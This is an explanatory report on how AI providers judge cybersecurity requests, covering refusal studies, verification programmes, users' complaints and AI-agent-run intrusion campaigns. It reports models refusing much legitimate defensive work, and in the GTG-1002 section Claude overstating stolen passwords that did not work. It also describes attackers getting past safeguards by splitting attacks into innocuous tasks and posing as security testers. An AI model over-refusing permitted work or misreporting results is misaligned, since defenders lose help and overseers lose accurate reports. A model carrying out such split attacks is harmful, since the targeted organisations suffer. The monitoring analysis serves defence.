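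The models refused most often when asked to help with tasks that defenders urgently need done. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. The researchers could predict refusals fairly well from the overall meaning of a prompt (AUC of 0.83), but barely better than chance from attack words and claims of permission (0.57). The models seem to have refused prompts that resembled harmful ones, regardless of who sent them.

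The exact rates are out of date, because the newest model in the study was Llama 3.3. But it is still reasonable to distrust a claim of permission typed into a prompt. Microsoft has seen attackers tell models to respond as a "trusted cybersecurity analyst", and a provider that accepted such statements would be easy for attackers to fool. Evidence of permission is useful only if it comes from outside the prompt.

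### Verifying defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that check who a security professional is and then relax some of the restrictions on their account.

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes two categories that the company blocks by default. "Prohibited use" covers activities with little or no legitimate purpose, such as writing ransomware. "High-risk dual use" covers activities that defenders also need, such as exploiting a flaw to show that it is real. Approved users can do some of the dual-use work, but prohibited uses remain blocked for them.

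The current terms are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page that describes three levels of access.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Two weeks, but currently longer |
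| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None, and the US government takes part in the review |

Applicants for Red Team Access must provide information that a label on a prompt could not supply. A penetration testing firm needs proof in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly listed flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, that at least two of its testers have offensive security certificates, and that it has recent work for a client. A company's internal team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

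Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, so a genuine freelance penetration tester cannot get the access level meant for penetration testing. Firms need separate approval to use the programme for client work. Approved users may still have requests blocked, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time.

OpenAI counts dual-use work as cyber abuse if the user means harm, has no permission or goes beyond the permission they were given, but a stage label doesn't show whether any of these is true.

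OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company's usual filters "can also block legitimate defensive work". The company's Daybreak programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue removes those filters for approved defenders, and Daybreak Red adds models that are trained specially for security work and refuse less. OpenAI compared them on its own set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher permissions.

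| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself still refused them. Blue may help much more with everyday defensive work, which this test didn't cover.

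One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, and the three other set-ups refused. The Russian-speaking criminals in OpenAI's October 2025 case also wanted code to extract cookies from browsers. Both requests would get the stage label Credential Access, but OpenAI now provides this kind of help to people it has approved and refuses it to others.

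OpenAI has since added newer models. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but need Red to get fewer refusals from Astra. Individuals must also have a paid plan and a physical security key, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* (2026) reports that they must pass a government ID check. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, the programme has approved 2,000 organisations, which together have thousands of defenders.

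OpenAI warns that it may still block an approved user's request if the request seems "too ambiguous to safely complete". When OpenAI corrected a technical error in its verification process, it removed access from the affected Blue users, who had to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

### Complaints from blocked users

Verification helps only those willing and able to complete it. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for simple security problems in a product they were working on. Claude Code found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to waiting days for approval, handing over an ID and giving up any exemption from data retention to get permission to protect their own service.

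Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, notes that Anthropic's usage policy expressly allows people to test systems they own or operate. The policy also says a block doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule. The engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an openly available model. Cornelißen adds that this is one person's experience and that the post doesn't name the Claude model involved.

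Loukides reports a similar problem in the O'Reilly Radar newsletter. A routine had worked every day for about two months until Claude Sonnet 5 refused to run it. According to Anthropic's error message, its safeguards were "intentionally broad" and could flag legitimate security work. A smaller Claude model ran the routine without trouble, and GPT-5.6 ran a very similar one. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes a better experience, in which Anthropic approved an application for dual-use work after a few days.

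Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Writing for Cisco's threat intelligence group, Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that increasingly restrictive models slow security teams down as they respond to an attack. These accounts show that the problem is real but not how common it is, because people whose requests go through have little reason to write about it.

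Providers are also under pressure to block more requests. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* (2026) notes that the US government restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in June, at least partly because of a report that users could get past the models' guardrails.

The blog ./techtipsy argues that criminals don't need approval, because they can use open models with the refusals removed. This is a good argument against blocking requests that any open model would answer just as well, but a weaker one when only the leading models can help.

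A stage label by itself is a poor reason to block anyone, because an engineer and a criminal can get the same label. A provider could instead let the request through, keep the label and wait for further evidence, which an innocent user wouldn't notice. Waiting is riskier when a request could do serious harm straight away, such as one for a working exploit against a flaw that nobody has fixed, so it makes more sense to ask for verification first.

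Approved accounts still need monitoring, because a criminal could steal one or a genuine tester could go beyond what the client agreed to. Stage labels could be more useful here than for ordinary accounts, because a penetration test has an agreed scope. If the hospital allows its tester to move between machines until 30 June but forbids copying patient data, a Lateral Movement label on 20 June would be expected. The same label in August, or an Exfiltration label on a request involving patient records, would be a reason to call the hospital. To make that comparison, the provider would need the targets, dates and limits of each test, which aren't among the documents that Anthropic asks applicants to prepare.

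## Attacks run by AI agents, and what stage labels miss

A user can ask a model for help with an attack one stage at a time, or give an AI agent a target and let it work through the stages itself. An agent's tool calls leave a detailed record, which a provider can label with ATT&CK tactics. But the provider may learn little from those labels about what makes this kind of attacker dangerous.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

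The best-documented case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

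The attackers built a scaffold, which is code and tools around a model that let it carry out many steps without a person. Their scaffold connected Claude Code mainly to freely available security-testing tools. It split each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a system or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

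Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People made the main decisions.

| Part of the attack | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose them |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the targets' systems | Gave general direction |
| Breaking in | Found flaws and tested ways to exploit them | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and tried them on other systems | Approved the use of stolen passwords |
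| Stealing data | Searched the data and sorted it by value | Approved what to take |

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to get from the first scan to exploring the victim's internal services. The human operator's part in that work took two to ten minutes.

Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, and doesn't credit any particular stage or sequence of stages. It then established from the pace of the activity that the work was automated. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen information and not explaining things to a person. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

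A monitor that judged each of Claude's tasks separately would have had the same difficulty as one that judges a single session. The attackers' scaffold recorded how far each attack had progressed and combined results across sessions. A stateful monitor would need to build a very similar record of its own.

### Thirty techniques and a score of 100

The GTG-1002 campaign scored the maximum of 100 in Anthropic's study of banned accounts. Guru and colleagues found that it used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK, which was comparable to dozens of medium-risk attackers. Ranking accounts by the number of distinct stages would therefore have put the group near the top, but among many less dangerous accounts.

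Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration. Claude linked the techniques into one operation and chose its next steps as it learned about each network, which a list of techniques doesn't show.

The explanation is plausible, but the score is weak evidence for it. A state-sponsored group that broke into government agencies would have received many of the points for threat intelligence matches and consequences even if people had typed every command. A better test would need more than one campaign. It would compare groups with similar victims and techniques, only some of which used an agent to link the steps.

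### The case for new ATT&CK categories

Guru and colleagues argue that ATT&CK should add categories for orchestration, for an agent's choice of targets and for decisions it makes during an attack. They point out that all of their observations fitted existing categories, while the behaviour that set the most dangerous attackers apart had no ID. The first point is weak evidence, because they produced the observations by matching activity to ATT&CK. The second is stronger, because two attackers who use the same 30 techniques will have identical ATT&CK profiles, even if one works by hand over several months and the other uses an agent to attack 30 organisations at once.

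The proposed categories would be "cross-cutting", so they would apply alongside the existing tactics. This makes sense because an attacker can use orchestration to pursue any tactic's goal. A provider could label a tool call Lateral Movement and separately record whether a person or a model chose that step.

Recent cases show why the provider should also record who chose the target. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes two campaigns reported by the security companies CrowdStrike and Kaspersky, one by Vapor Panda, a Chinese-linked espionage group, and the other against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes another attacker who used a DeepSeek model to choose targets as well as to write code.

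| Attacker | Who chose the targets | Who chose the next step |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | Mostly Claude, with people approving major steps |
| Vapor Panda | People | Mostly agents, with an operator intervening at some decisions |
| The group attacking educational institutions | People | People until after the break-in, then a model |
| The attacker in Unit 42's case | DeepSeek, at least in part | DeepSeek, at least in part |

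Guru and colleagues list autonomous choice of targets among the behaviours that distinguish the most dangerous attackers, but people chose the targets in their leading example. A single label for "autonomous attack" would not show whether people or the AI chose the targets. The degree of autonomy can also change during a campaign, as it did in the attacks on educational institutions, so a provider would need to record it for each part of the activity.

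ATT&CK 20, which MITRE released four months after the proposal, meets only part of the demand. It added techniques that involve AI and an entry for the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Analysts can use the entry to study that operation as a whole, but neither the entry nor any of the 15 Enterprise tactics gives them a general label for orchestration. Anthropic is developing its own signals for automated sequences and decisions that don't fit ATT&CK.

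### CISA and the unchanged techniques

*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) dated 30 November, covers software that uses language models to automate stages of an attack. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks at US federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It concluded that the frameworks let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but "do not change" attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures or the flaws they target.

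One of the frameworks is ARTEX, which a developer released in July 2026 for authorised security tests. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX's agents turn it into commands, using whichever outside model the user has connected. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) supports CISA's conclusion by matching the observed activity to existing ATT&CK techniques, from scanning to lateral movement. Security executives interviewed in Zurier's *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026) also agreed that familiar methods were being used at a new speed.

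Most of CISA's advice to people who defend networks works whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. This includes fixing flaws in websites, strengthening log-in checks and dividing a network into separate parts. A new ATT&CK category for orchestration would therefore do little to improve these defences.

An AI provider has a different problem: deciding which of its many accounts to investigate. If dangerous and less dangerous accounts use the same techniques, as both CISA and Guru and colleagues give reason to expect, the provider needs another way to tell them apart. CISA's alert suggests speed and scale. Its detection advice includes watching for "high-volume bursts of activity", which describe how an attacker works rather than which technique they use.

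The two positions are therefore compatible. GTG-1002 does not count against CISA's claim, because it used no technique missing from ATT&CK, or against Anthropic's, because it does not show that lists of techniques could pick out the most dangerous accounts.

Whether orchestration belongs in ATT&CK or in a separate record is still disputed. A defender can often see that commands are arriving quickly, but usually can't tell whether a model or a prewritten script chose them. An AI provider can read the agent's plans and see the model choosing them. Providers could start recording orchestration now without waiting for MITRE, but a shared definition would help companies compare cases and avoid inconsistent labels like Microsoft and OpenAI's.

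### From weeks to hours

Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) calls attacks with these frameworks "machine-speed intrusions". According to the FBI, some ARTEX attacks have gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports another case from Google's research, in which attackers compromised a cloud resource, then used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours.

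Published command rates vary widely. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in an hour. For the Vapor Panda campaign, bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026) reports more than 1,500 commands an hour, about 37 times the human rate.

An attack can take weeks even if an agent completes the most damaging part in under an hour. Zorz's account of the Kaspersky case gives unusually clear timings. The tactics in the last column follow ATT&CK's definitions and aren't Kaspersky's labels.

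| Time | What happened | Likely tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Start | People broke in through a database server | Initial Access |
| About a day | People explored the network | Discovery |
| Two weeks | The attackers were quiet | None |
| First two minutes after they installed the agent | The agent secured its foothold and examined the machine | Persistence, Discovery |
| About five hours | The agent mapped the Windows domain | Discovery |
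| Less than an hour, a few days later | The agent moved to other machines, extracted passwords and exported a database | Lateral Movement, Credential Access, Collection |

The provider needs to keep labels for a long time and check them often. A monitor that kept only a week of labels would have lost those from the break-in by the time the agent arrived. Even with a month of labels, a monitor that checked them once a day could easily have missed the final hour until it was over.

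Suppose an attack takes three hours and could start at any time of day. If the provider reviews accounts once every 24 hours, the chance that the whole attack falls between two reviews is 1 − 3/24, or about 88%. With hourly reviews, at least two reviews would take place during the attack, but an analyst who took four hours to investigate a flag would still be too late. So the provider would need to decide beforehand what the system may do by itself, such as pausing an agent's access to its tools until someone has looked at the account.

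High speed also makes some measures of progression useless. An agent that runs 1,500 commands an hour would make 4,500 tool calls in three hours. A labeller that assigned one tactic to each call and was right 95% of the time would mislabel about 225 of them. If the agent really used only one tactic and the errors were spread evenly, each of the other 14 tactics would receive about 16 false labels. A harmless agent checking a company's computers could then appear to go through every stage of an attack, and waiting for a stage to appear twice before counting it would no longer help. Labelling completed tasks, such as "mapped the domain", would be more sensible than giving every command equal weight.

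### What an agent's transcript adds

If one agent carries out the whole attack, a single transcript may contain evidence that would otherwise be spread over several sessions, including tool results showing whether the agent entered another system.

The model's own account of its success is less reliable than the results its tools return. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. A labeller that relied on Claude's summary could record Credential Access as complete when the attempt had failed. The labeller should instead check the tool result, such as whether the log-in succeeded.

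An automated attack doesn't always leave one complete transcript, though. GTG-1002 gave tasks to separate Claude agents, and Vapor Panda's version of ARTEX used a main agent, planners and workers that shared what they learned. A provider would have to link the agents' sessions to reconstruct the attack. Shared account details and close timing should make this easier than linking a user's requests from different months, but an attacker can also spread the work across providers. In a ten-hour attack that Unit 42 investigated, the attacker called several leading models in parallel and passed information between agents in text files, so any one provider might have seen only a fraction of the attack.

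The number of organisations targeted may be more useful than stage labels for telling an attacker's agent from a tester's. An authorised tester using ARTEX can also work quickly and may go through exactly the same stages. But Vapor Panda used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, including foreign ministries, defence companies and telecom providers. It would be very unusual for one tester to have permission from all of them. A provider that could see the agent's tool calls could count the unrelated organisations the agent was trying to enter.

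This count could be misleadingly high, because researchers who scan the internet also contact many organisations, and one company's systems may use dozens of names and addresses. Attempts to log in with other people's passwords would be better evidence than scans. The count would also miss an agent that attacks a single hospital. Still, it measures one of the changes CISA describes, which the number of ATT&CK tactics doesn't.

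### When the provider has no transcript

Anthropic could investigate GTG-1002 because the group used Claude. After some break-ins, though, the group seems to have handed its access to the hacked systems over to other teams, whose work might never have appeared in Claude's records.

Most known ARTEX attacks give Western providers even less evidence. ARTEX can use Claude or GPT models, but the FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on attackers' systems. They were capable and cheap, and showed no noticeable safeguards when the attacker described the work as a penetration test. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that Vapor Panda used DeepSeek along with another commercial model. The second model's provider might have had requests from part of the attack to label, but Anthropic and OpenAI would have had none unless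 that model was theirs.

If an attacker uses a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's online service, DeepSeek receives the requests and could label them. But the models are open-weight, so an attacker can also download one and run it privately, leaving no provider with requests to label. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects a Chinese-linked group of running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, which kept its prompts away from commercial monitoring.

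The developer of the ARTEX framework took down its code on 8 October 2026, but copies and a commercial version remained available. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers counted 8,427 internet addresses with exposed ARTEX control panels, about 90% of which first appeared after the takedown. Some panels may belong to authorised testers, and one panel may have had several addresses over time, so this isn't a count of attackers, but it does suggest that ARTEX is still spreading despite the takedown.

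For attacks like these, the victim's network may be the only place to detect the stages as they happen. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that such agents sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. The FBI similarly describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy, but warns that defenders may have little time to respond before the attack succeeds.

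Investigators sometimes recover an attacker's transcripts after the attack, as CrowdStrike did with Vapor Panda's. These can't help a provider stop that attack, but they could give researchers studying stage labels the dated records of real attacks they badly need, with both the agent's decisions and the results of its commands. Researchers could label the recovered sessions and compare them with transcripts from authorised tests that used the same framework. They could then measure whether the order of the stages, the speed of the work or the number of targets best distinguishes real attacks from tests.
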